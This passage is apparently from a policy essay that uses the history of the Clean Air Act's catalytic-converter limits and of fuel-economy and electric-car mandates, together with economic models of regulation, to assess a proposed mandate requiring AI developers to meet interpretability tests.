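| Two firms | Free to revise | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

A single firm does no research unless the regulator commits to a standard, because any progress would bring a stricter one. With two firms, commitment makes little difference, because a firm that holds back risks the other innovating and using the resulting standard against it.

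Puller also varied how easily the firms could copy each other. Each firm's innovation is 0.08 when none of its technology leaks to its rival, 0.06 when a fifth leaks, 0.02 when three-fifths leaks, and zero when four-fifths leaks. Innovation falls because a firm gains no advantage from a standard that its rival can meet with copied technology.

Differences in compliance costs between firms have less regular effects. If one firm's costs are somewhat higher than the other's, the lower-cost firm has almost no reason to do extra research, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep the market competitive. If the gap is larger, the lower-cost firm may innovate heavily to drive its rival out of the market. For part of this range, there is more innovation when the regulator cannot commit than when it can. If the gap is larger still, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller warns that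 these results are sensitive to the equations and numbers he chose, and he did not test the model statistically.

He does give some examples of firms that seem to have used regulation against their rivals. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research suggesting that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply by changing the composition of petrol. It did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. The chemicals company DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and supported an international phase-out that its smaller competitors were badly prepared for. Some analysts think DuPont wanted to regain market share, though it may also have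 believed the science.

Regulators should therefore be careful about the source of their evidence. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) combines a formal model with a study of American health and safety standards, and finds that companies sometimes obtain stricter rules on their own products by strategically providing scientific information. A developer ahead in interpretability could do the same by supplying evidence that favoured its own technique as the official test. That prospect would give it a strong incentive to do research before the rule was written, but the rule could tie every other developer to one method.

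More competition does not always lead to more research. *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller‐Wolf, 2020) models a regulator that is more likely to tighten a standard if more firms can already meet it. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, an aggressive regulator of this kind gets more firms to adopt a clean technology once it exists, but may discourage them from developing it if competition is intense. One plausible reason is that a firm earns little from an invention that all its competitors soon adopt. Firms would be more likely to race to pass an interpretability test if the winner could expect to keep its lead for a while.

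### Making enforcement more likely

If developers doubt the threat, lawmakers can try to raise *q* directly. Kleit suggests using administrative procedures as a commitment device. For a mandate, this could mean requiring the regulator to hold hearings, publish evidence and survive a court challenge before postponing the deadline. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, suggest a remedy from monetary policy, where many governments leave interest rates to an independent central bank.

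Hepburn and colleagues worried that a government might set a high carbon tax, wait for firms to invest in clean technology, and then cut the tax to win votes. An AI developer might similarly worry about being the only one to take the rule seriously. If it spent $2 billion on passing and the government then suspended the rule for everyone, its rivals would have saved $2 billion by ignoring the law. A suspension clause could reduce this risk by allowing postponement only if no developer had passed. That would raise *q* to nearly 1 for any developer whose rival succeeded. The clause would not discourage joint delay, though, because it would still allow postponement if every developer failed.

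A standard can induce research even if enforcement is uncertain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a government may sometimes do best to regulate with a probability below one, and that such a threat can be credible. In the earlier example with one developer, any probability above 0.3 made the first $300 million of research worth funding. But developers have to believe enforcement is that likely, and they can also spend money to make it less likely.

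Lobbying may be the better investment. Suppose that *V* is $10 billion, *q* is 0.9, and a developer has only a 10 per cent chance of being ready. Cutting *q* to 0.8 would save the developer $900 million on average, the same as raising its chance of being ready to 20 per cent. If the lobbying would cost $50 million and the research $300 million, the developer would lobby first. The saving from lobbying is largest when the developer is least likely to pass. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to lobby against a strict rule when the problem is very difficult, and a procedure that makes postponement slow and public would be especially valuable in that case.

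### Why interpretability is a difficult case

The ratchet effect gives developers a reason to avoid research that would make a burdensome rule feasible. Suppose a company invents a reliable way to detect planted flaws, but using it on every new model would cost $200 million a year in computing power. A legislature can hardly require the method until the company publishes it. A company that expects such a requirement might study something else or keep its results quiet. Breitscheidel and Gersbach mention a similar claim about pollution control, that a "cartel of silence" among engineers prevented the government from tightening its rules.

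Companies also have reasons to do the research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list three: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. They suggest that rules requiring explainable decisions could lead to technical advances that also help prevent accidents. That seems right once a rule is in force or certain to arrive. Before then, the research makes the rule more likely, and a company that dislikes the rule must weigh that against the benefits. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 24 per cent of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so these companies were not avoiding the subject. But published papers don't show what a company chose not to study or publish.

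Publication can also weaken the incentive to do research. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research less problematic to publish than some work on defending models against attack. Publishing it openly is good for the field, but it creates conditions like the high-leakage cases in Puller's model, where firms stop innovating because their rivals can use the results. If A publishes a method that lets B pass as well, A has paid $2 billion and B almost nothing, so each developer would prefer the other to do the research.

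Under a mandate, a method that determined who could sell a frontier model would be worth billions of dollars, and its inventor would have good reason to keep it secret. Research spending might rise while publication fell, and university researchers could lose access to the most important results. Patents might help, as they helped Unocal, because an inventor can publish a patented method and still charge for it. The government could also pay for the research and require publication. Puller mentions public-interest research as a possible remedy when a monopolist has an incentive to suppress innovation, and a similar argument applies if developers hold back because they would have to share their findings.

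The most serious problem may be a shortage of ideas rather than money, in which case *p*′(*I*) is small however large the penalty is. Suppose $300 million raises the chance of being ready by one percentage point instead of ten. Even with certain enforcement, the research would be worth only $100 million to a developer with $10 billion at stake, and *V* would have to exceed $30 billion before the research paid. Lawmakers cannot raise *q* above 1, so a firm commitment to enforce the mandate cannot make up for very poor research prospects.

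Poor prospects of success also make enforcement less likely. A developer that thinks its rivals will fail expects the regulator to yield, so it has less reason to try, and failure becomes even more likely. Breitscheidel and Gersbach model only research that is likely to succeed, and for convenience assume that it always does. Puller likewise assumes that spending produces a predictable amount of innovation and that firms could meet any standard if they spent enough. These assumptions are reasonable for a carmaker improving a known kind of exhaust device, but quite doubtful for a developer that has to detect every serious form of deception. These models therefore probably make a mandate of that kind look more promising than it is.

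A mandate could also influence which research developers choose. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) reports that some experts think regulation discourages risky innovation, because firms prefer to comply using established methods, even expensive ones. A developer facing a deadline in two years might hire 200 engineers to improve existing probes and sparse autoencoders rather than ten scientists to look for a better theory. That would be sensible if current methods were nearly good enough. If they were not, the mandate would increase spending on interpretability without producing adequate methods much sooner.

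CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about whole industries. Strict European rules benefited some chemical and green-technology firms because they rewarded capabilities in which those firms already had an advantage, while digital rules often failed to produce globally competitive companies. For AI, the models likewise suggest that a narrow standard slightly beyond present methods would give developers a realistic chance of passing and a reason to worry that a rival might pass first. A demand for complete understanding would give them much less reason to worry about rivals.

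### Weak rules in the wrong place

A mandate could also fail by applying to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialist companies that adapt it for particular uses, such as medicine. The regulator sets minimum safety levels for the developer, the specialists or both. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer builds the system, and each specialist decides whether to improve it further.

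An example based on the simplest version of their model, which has one specialist, shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each company $1 million, and a company's cost, in millions of dollars, is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds half a unit, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes $750,000.

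Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.9 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can choose to add no safety, knowing the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist does all the safety work and makes $90,000, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer makes $900,000, more than before. The rule meant to protect the product's safety has lowered it from 1 to 0.9.

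Laufer and colleagues found that this can happen in a wide range of cases, provided that without regulation the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. They also found that suitable standards for both companies can make both better off. If the law in the example requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the final product, each company adds 0.6 and makes $840,000. Both gain because, under the rule, each can count on the other to do its share.

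These results do not show whether an interpretability mandate would produce the missing science. The regulator in the model imposes strict penalties, so companies have no reason to hope for a suspension. The model has only one general-purpose developer, so there is no race between rivals. It also treats safety as a quantity that companies can buy at a known cost, but no developer knows how much it would cost to understand a frontier model.

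The model is more useful for deciding who should bear the duty. A law might require hospitals to explain AI-assisted diagnoses without requiring anything of the AI's developer. The developer could then cut its interpretability work and leave hospitals to buy post-hoc explanations, even though the developer has the weights, the activations and most of the expertise.

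## The 1970 Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The American car industry of the 1960s behaved much like the industry in Yao's model, in which firms choose their research jointly and the regulator has to guess what they can do. In 1964 it announced sudden progress on pollution controls, but only after California had certified devices from independent firms, which looked suspicious. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since at least 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on them from outsiders.

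The companies settled in October 1969 by agreeing to a consent decree. According to Miller and Solomon, the decree, which expired in 1982, barred them from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission limits. In terms of Puller's model, the decree reduced leakage between the firms and made each choose its own research. Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments 14 months after the settlement. Because the two changes came so close together, it is hard to tell how much of the later progress was due to the new law and how much to restored competition.

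Less coercive federal policies had achieved little. Greco (1971), in *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970*, notes that by September 1970 the federal government had not approved a single state plan under the 1967 air quality law. That law had also authorised $215 million over three years for research on sulphur emissions from sources such as power plants, but the government had spent only an estimated $82 million. Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car, so the government had to shape the market. But according to Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Myers wanted engineers to oppose any fixed limit because he expected innovation to make ever stricter limits feasible.

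### The limits and the escape clause

Congress still chose fixed limits. *Public Law 91-604* (1970) required cars from the 1975 model year onwards to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the rules allowed for 1970 models. From the 1976 model year, nitrogen oxide emissions had to be at least 90 per cent below the average measured on 1971 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned these percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car without controls emitted roughly 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile, respectively. Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first.

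A manufacturer could not sell a new car without a certificate that cars of its type met the emission standards. The penalty was up to $10,000 per vehicle, which was more than most new cars cost, so a company that sold 100,000 uncertified cars could owe $1 billion.

The law also contained a suspension clause. A manufacturer could ask the EPA to postpone a limit by one year, and the agency had 60 days to decide. It could agree only if four conditions held:

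- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The industry had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and the EPA's other information, did not indicate that such technology was available.

If the EPA granted a company a suspension, it had to set an interim limit at the strictest level that available technology could achieve, taking account of cost. The company would therefore still have to make cleaner cars.

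Several other provisions made the EPA less dependent on carmakers' claims. It had to test any emission control system submitted to it and publish the results, so an independent inventor could prove that a device worked without persuading a carmaker to adopt it. The National Academy would report on feasibility every six months. The EPA could also ban any fuel additive that significantly impaired an emission control device, a power that turned out to be essential.

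### How the catalysts work

Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons remain in exhaust because the engine has not burned its fuel completely. An oxidation catalyst finishes the job. The exhaust flows through a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets coated with a metal such as platinum or palladium. Molecules stick briefly to the metal, where they react with oxygen much faster than they would in the open gas. Carbon monoxide becomes carbon dioxide,

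2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂,

and hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water. The reactions do not use up the metal, so in principle one device can last for years.

Lead stops a catalytic converter from working. Oil companies added lead compounds to petrol to prevent engine knock, and the lead coated the catalyst's metal so that the exhaust could no longer reach it. Ordinary petrol contained about two grams of lead per gallon. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams per gallon generally available by July 1974. Texaco doubted that it could deliver petrol with less than 0.07 grams to service stations. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phasing out of lead in American petrol from the rules that required unleaded fuel in new cars with catalytic converters. To meet their standard with catalysts, the carmakers needed the government to regulate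 the oil companies too.

Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove because they have to lose oxygen, whereas the other two pollutants have to gain it. The early remedy was to feed some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature of combustion but made the cars of the time less powerful and less efficient. A three-way catalyst, which usually includes the metal rhodium, treats all three pollutants at once by using one to clean up another:

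2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂.

A three-way catalyst works only if the engine burns about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of petrol. More air leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and less air leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. An ordinary carburettor could not hold the ratio closely enough, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that continually corrected the mixture. Manufacturers could meet the limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by improving a known device, but meeting the limit for nitrogen oxides required sensors and cheap electronics that the industry did not have in 1970.

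### The refusal of 1972

Volvo applied for a suspension of the 1975 limits in March 1972. International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon did the same. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, held hearings in April and refused all five applications on 12 May.

Ruckelshaus's evidence for the refusal was mixed at best. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit's review of his decision, describes data from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and similar devices. Only one car had met both limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences had reported in January that the necessary technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might be able to comply if, among other things, they could replace the catalyst and the fuel contained little enough lead.

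Ruckelshaus therefore had to predict how the cars would perform. For Ford and Chrysler he used the formula

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor,

and made adjustments for leaded fuel, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalyst. His average deterioration factor for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars was 0.80, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, comfortably within the limit. The Academy's gives 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit.

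The prediction for General Motors was even less direct. The company had mostly tested a different kind of catalyst from the one the EPA thought best. The agency took the untreated exhaust of a General Motors car and calculated how clean it would be with a converter that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

George Allen, an EPA official who sat on the hearing panel, explained why the agency might refuse a suspension even if it was unsure. The companies could apply again if nobody could comply in 1975, and the EPA could then relax the limit. But the agency probably could not reverse a suspension if the technology turned out to exist, because many people would have relied on the decision.

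### Who has to prove what is possible

The court disagreed in February 1973 and sent the case back to the EPA. The statute required the companies to establish that the technology was not available. The court held that they had done so by submitting the only test results anyone had, nearly all of which showed cars failing. The EPA could still refuse their request based on a prediction, but only if it showed that its prediction method was reliable, which it had not done.

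The judges reached this view by comparing the harm each possible mistake would do. A needless suspension would do modest environmental harm, since 1974 models would already be much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing a suspension could do grave economic harm, because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. The court thought the EPA would undoubtedly never use its theoretical power to shut the industry down. Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown was in sight. The court and Muskie therefore both saw the problem of time inconsistency years before Kleit described it.

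Allen also overlooked how relaxing the limit late would hurt the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford retooled its factories for the strict limit and the EPA then relaxed it because General Motors could not meet it, Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and ran worse. An early suspension would treat the two companies more equally. An AI developer would run the same risk as Ford if it spent $2 billion on a test that the government later waived for everyone.

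The companies lost on some points. General Motors argued that technology was "available" only if it existed when a company applied, but the court allowed the EPA to consider likely progress before production began. The court was also inclined to agree that the law could reduce the choice of models and engines, so long as the industry could meet basic demand for new cars. It did not order a suspension, because the EPA had not yet decided whether the companies had acted in good faith. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back but thought judges should not evaluate deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let its critics challenge its methods before it decided.

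The ruling sensibly considers the harm of a mistaken refusal, but it leaves regulators in a difficult position. Companies ran most of the tests that counted as evidence against the standard, and a company that tries half-heartedly can report plenty of failures. The good-faith condition is supposed to keep such failures from counting, but good faith is hard to judge from outside. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could submit a hundred failed attempts to detect deception in its model, and the regulator would have to show that some method could be expected to work. In the catalyst case, the EPA could at least point to one car that had passed.

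### California first

Ruckelshaus held two more weeks of hearings and announced his new decision in April 1973. The text appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). By then the automakers disagreed about catalysts. Chrysler and most foreign manufacturers did not want to use them on any 1975 model. Ford and General Motors were willing to fit them to cars sold in California, and proposed interim limits that would require them there.

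Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but held Ford and General Motors to their offer. He set interim limits for California, which accounted for about a tenth of new car sales, and looser ones for the rest of the country.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
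| California interim limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | – |

He expected the California limits to require a catalyst on every ordinary passenger car, and the national limits to require few. His main worry had shifted from the chemistry to manufacturing. If the whole industry adopted catalysts in a single year, a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly might stop production across the country. Starting with a tenth of the market would limit the harm from early mistakes and let every manufacturer learn from them. Manufacturers ended up fitting catalysts to most 1975 cars nationwide, partly because a catalyst let them retune the engine to use less fuel.

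The decision also mentions that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazdas, planned to sell cars that could achieve very low emissions without a catalyst. Honda's engine ignited a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture in a separate chamber, and the flame then spread into a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The lean mixture burned more completely and at a lower temperature, so the engine produced less of all three pollutants.

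Honda's engine undermined the claim that no carmaker could meet the 1975 limits, but it did not show that the whole industry could. No one at the hearings seriously argued that the industry could satisfy basic demand in 1975 without building conventional engines in roughly the usual numbers. One small company's success was therefore not enough to make enforcement likely. A rival's success does make enforcement likely in the game between two developers, but in practice the rival must also be able to supply the market. That condition might be easier to meet in AI, because a developer that passed an interpretability test could serve many new customers by renting more computers, while a carmaker would have to build factories.

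Honda did something similar in 1995. California had adopted a limit for "ultra-low-emission" cars that American companies criticised as unrealistically expensive. According to Miller and Solomon, Honda announced a petrol engine that met the limit at reasonable cost, and a Ford spokesperson replied that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles that did.

### Four postponements

The April 1973 decision was the first of four postponements of the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits. The EPA also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year that summer. After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974* extended the national interim limits through 1976. It moved the original limits to 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and to 1978 for nitrogen oxides. It also let manufacturers apply for another one-year suspension of the hydrocarbon and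 carbon monoxide limits. The EPA granted that suspension in March 1975, largely because it was concerned that catalysts might emit a mist of sulphuric acid.

By the summer of 1977, the companies were about to start building 1978 models that did not meet the limits. They could not legally sell these cars, so Congress had to choose between changing the law and letting the assembly lines close. In August it passed the 1977 amendments, which delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. The amendments also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, starting in 1981.

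| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | When new cars had to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers up to 7.0 for some 1981 and 1982 models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 from 1981; 0.4 phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

The 1970 law thus missed its deadlines. The first two limits were five or six years late for most cars, and the third was about two decades late. But the law still secured most of the reduction in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide on time, even as it was being weakened. The national interim limits for 1975 were 83 per cent below an uncontrolled car's emissions of both pollutants, compared with about 95 per cent for the original limits. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* also reports substantial progress by the mid-1970s,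 although MECA represents the companies that make emission controls and so has an interest in strict limits.

The law set the same penalty for the same companies for each pollutant, but it had much less success with nitrogen oxides, for which the technology was least developed. This fits the economic argument that a larger penalty cannot make up for poor research prospects. The nitrogen oxide limit was also the one that Congress weakened as well as postponed.

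### Costs and unkept promises

Critics of the law can point first to its drawbacks. The National Academy expected the 1975 controls to make cars slower, less fuel-efficient and more likely to stall, especially when cold. It estimated that recirculating exhaust could cut fuel economy by up to 12 per cent compared with 1973 prototypes.

The court worried that drivers would respond by keeping their old cars, so that a stricter limit could make the air dirtier. This is possible, but only if a fairly large share of drivers did so. Suppose 100 drivers are due to replace uncontrolled cars and all drive the same distance. If they all buy cars that just meet the 1974 hydrocarbon limit, together they emit 300 grams for every mile each one drives. With cars that just meet the original 1975 limit, they emit 41 grams. Each driver who keeps an old car adds about 8.3 grams, so 32 of the 100 would have to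 keep theirs before the strict limit led to more emissions than the 1974 one. Only 14 would have to do so before it led to more emissions than the interim limit of 1.5 grams per mile. The court's argument therefore supports an interim limit much better than it supports leaving the 1974 rules alone.

A short deadline can also narrow research. According to the D.C. Circuit, Congress had expected the law to make companies study new types of engine. Instead, the companies worked mostly on devices to clean the exhaust of the existing engine, in which they had invested billions of dollars. Many experts at the time thought this was a dead end. They were wrong about cars, since the piston engine with a three-way catalyst became very clean. But the companies' choice is the one ITIF's experts would predict, and it could have turned out badly. An AI developer with a similar deadline might also prefer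 to add a monitor to an existing kind of model rather than design a model that is easier to understand.

The most serious complaint concerns the promises Congress made to the public. The Act set deadlines for clean air as well as for clean cars, but in the summer of 1977 the air in most American cities still violated federal standards. *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, an article from Resources for the Future, describes unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement hampered by court disputes. When a law's deadlines are repeatedly missed, companies may learn to expect the next delay. Carmakers in 1977 had good reason to think Congress would give way, and it did. Later deadlines might have been more honest, but they might also have led to fewer catalysts by 1975.

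### Why it worked as far as it did

Johnson concludes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions without regulation. She adds that by the 1980s engineers were using electronics to optimise combustion for its own sake, and that nobody had foreseen that emission and safety rules would help turn the car into a computerised machine. Her claim about carmakers is hard to test, but the industry's record before 1970 supports it.

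How the EPA carried out the law probably mattered as much as the limits themselves. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the Clean Air Act with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags, which applied to the same carmakers. They argue that how regulators implement a technology-forcing rule strongly affects whether companies develop and adopt new technology. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new American cars until the late 1990s. With emissions, the EPA refused the carmakers' first request for a delay. This kept them under threat of enforcement through 1972, when they still had time to develop catalysts for 1975. When the EPA later granted a delay, it required catalysts in California in return.

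To bargain like this, the EPA had to know what was feasible, and at first nobody did. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the consent decree had created an information vacuum, because the carmakers could no longer share their emissions research. The EPA filled it between 1972 and 1975 through its own technical assessments and public hearings. It subpoenaed test results from companies that had not applied for a suspension, including catalyst suppliers. Through the hearings, both the agency and the companies learned how far each company had got. Chrysler could hardly claim that introducing catalysts in 1975 was impossible once Ford and General Motors had offered to do it.

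The EPA also had several advantages beyond its own skill. The basic chemistry of the oxidation catalyst was known before Congress acted, and some of the independent devices that California certified in 1964 were early catalytic converters. Emissions could also be measured, and anyone with the right equipment could check the results. Even so, companies used different test procedures in 1972 and often failed to explain their adjustments, and later manufacturers found ways to cheat the test. Finally, outside suppliers such as Engelhard, a catalyst maker, stood to profit if the standard survived, and they gave the EPA evidence that the carmakers had little reason to volunteer.

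Interpretability has weaker versions of some of these advantages. Planted-flaw audits show that investigators can sometimes find a hidden fault, which is perhaps comparable to the single car that passed in 1972. But that car passed the test the law used, whereas success in an audit is only indirect evidence that a method would find a flaw nobody had planted. Independent interpretability companies and university groups could fill Engelhard's role, but only if developers gave them access to frontier models, while a catalyst company could buy a Ford without needing the manufacturer's permission.

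A regulator could create some of the missing conditions before it imposed a ban. It could require developers to submit the results of their interpretability tests, including failures, and could test any method an outsider proposed, as the EPA had to do with emission controls. It could also begin with a small part of the market, such as models sold for use in power stations or banks. AI developers would not face the production problems that worried Ruckelshaus, but starting small would let regulators find out whether their test worked before every new model had to pass it.

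## Fuel-economy, electric-car and cellulosic-fuel mandates

In December 1975, after the exhaust limits had been postponed three times, Congress set a fuel-economy target for the same carmakers. Cars then averaged about 13 miles per gallon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). Each company's new cars had to average 27.5 by 1985. California added a quota for electric cars in 1990, and in 2007 Congress required oil companies to buy fuel made from grass and farm waste. Governments relaxed all three rules, even though regulators can easily count miles, cars and gallons.

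### Fuel economy

The 1985 target did not depend on a new invention. Small cars such as the Honda Civic already did better than 27.5 miles per gallon, but American companies earned most of their profits from large cars. Each company had to meet the target on average. If it sells *nᵢ* cars of model *i*, and that model does *mᵢ* miles per gallon, its average is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁/*m*₁ + *n*₂/*m*₂ + …).

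A company whose sales are half 20-mpg cars and half 40-mpg cars averages 26.7 mpg, not 30, because the 20-mpg cars burn two-thirds of the fuel.

Carmakers made most of the improvement with methods they already knew. They took roughly 1,000 pounds off the average car, fitted smaller engines and switched to front-wheel drive, which saves space and weight. Petrol prices roughly doubled between 1978 and 1981, which encouraged the same changes. In 1980 new cars averaged about 24 miles per gallon, although the law required only 20. This was probably due in large part to drivers wanting to spend less on petrol, though companies were also preparing for the 1985 standard. The standard seems to have mattered more once petrol became cheap. Petrol prices fell sharply in 1986, but the average fuel economy of new cars did not. Prices alone cannot explain that, though the standard may not have been the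 only other cause, since carmakers had already paid for the smaller designs.

The penalty for missing the fuel-economy standard was small. A company owed $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, so missing by one mile per gallon on a million cars cost $50 million. The Clean Air Act's maximum penalty for a million uncertified cars was $10 billion. Companies can easily believe that a government will impose a fine as small as the fuel-economy one, but it gives them less reason to change their cars. Some European luxury carmakers paid the fines for years instead of meeting the standard.

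The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, could lower the target if it judged that 27.5 miles per gallon exceeded the "maximum feasible" level. General Motors and Ford asked for a reduction in 1985, and NHTSA cut the standard to 26 for 1986 and did not restore 27.5 until 1990. Chrysler objected, because it had spent heavily on smaller cars and could meet the original target. The D.C. Circuit had worried in 1973 that a late relaxation of the exhaust limits would harm Ford in the same way.

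The standard for cars then stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon for two decades. For about six years from the mid-1990s, Congress barred NHTSA from spending money on raising it. A target that was ambitious in 1975 had become a technology-following standard, and carmakers used much of their later engineering progress to make cars more powerful and heavier rather than to improve fuel economy.

Light trucks had a lower standard than cars, at 20.7 miles per gallon from 1996 to 2004. Suppose a company sells 50 saloons that do 30 miles per gallon and 50 estate cars that do 21. Its average is 24.7, well short of the 27.5 required for cars. If it redesigns the estates so that they count as trucks, the saloons pass at 30 and the trucks at 21, but the vehicles use as much fuel as before. Minivans and sport utility vehicles, which replaced many estate cars, counted as trucks. Light trucks grew from about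 a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half by 2004. Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules* reports that NHTSA now agrees that the old classification encouraged manufacturers to design vehicles to qualify as trucks. An interpretability mandate with an easier test for research previews, for example, would encourage developers to release many more of them.

Regulators later tied each vehicle's target to its size, measured as the area between its wheels, and this became compulsory for cars in 2011. Companies could no longer comply just by selling smaller cars, so they had to improve the technology at each size. But the required average now depends on what people buy. If small cars have a target of 40 miles per gallon and large ones 30, a company that sells equal numbers of each must average 34.3. If all its customers switch to large cars, it only has to average 30.

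### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration's 2024 standards would have required an average of about 50 miles per gallon in 2031. Most press reports give 50.4, while National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) gives 49.3. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) explains that, in practice, a carmaker had to sell electric vehicles to offset its less efficient models or pay a fine. Congress reduced the fine to zero in 2025.

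NHTSA then published a rule on 30 September 2026 that lowers the 2031 requirement to 34.9 miles per gallon. The Department of Transportation puts the average for 2024 models at 30.1, so the old standard required an improvement of roughly two-thirds in seven years, while the new one requires 16 per cent. NHTSA estimates that the change will lower the average vehicle price by about $1,290. In its summary of the rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the agency also blames earlier standards for design decisions that did not match what families wanted.

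The rule takes effect on 30 November but changes the standards from the 2022 model year onwards, including for cars that companies have already sold. A manufacturer that spent money to meet the 2022 standard has now learned that it could have spent less. From the 2028 model year, the rule also ends credit trading, which let companies that beat the standard sell their surplus to companies that missed it. These sales had brought considerable revenue to electric-car companies such as Tesla and Rivian. The National Law Review notes that NHTSA delayed the end of trading partly because companies had invested in fuel-saving technology expecting to trade credits.

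California and 26 other states, counties and cities sued on 2 October, arguing that the new standards are not the "maximum feasible." Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says the standards for the next five years are lower than what American vehicles achieved in 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the Department's figure for 2024, and the two sides are probably measuring different things. Bonta particularly objects that NHTSA left existing electric vehicles out of its starting point. NHTSA thinks the law requires it to consider only what petrol and diesel vehicles, including hybrids that do not plug in, can achieve.

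The same two words in the statute have supported a standard of about 50 miles per gallon and one of about 35, two years apart. A law that told developers to understand their models "as far as feasible" would leave at least as much room for interpretation. Even if the lawsuit restores the earlier standard, it may change little for now, because a carmaker that missed the standard would owe no penalty. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* calls the rollback "largely symbolic" for this reason.

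A new government with different aims for the fuel-economy programme weakened it, even though hybrids and electric cars made 50 miles per gallon far more achievable in 2026 than 27.5 had looked in 1975. Likewise, a method that passed an interpretability test would not protect an interpretability mandate from a government that thought the mandate made AI too expensive.

### Electric cars

California's quota went much further beyond existing technology. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required the largest carmakers to ensure that 2 per cent of the cars they sold in the state from 1998 produced no exhaust emissions. The share was to rise to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. General Motors had shown an electric prototype, the Impact, that January, which probably encouraged the regulator. If so, the episode is a good example of Puller's ratchet effect.

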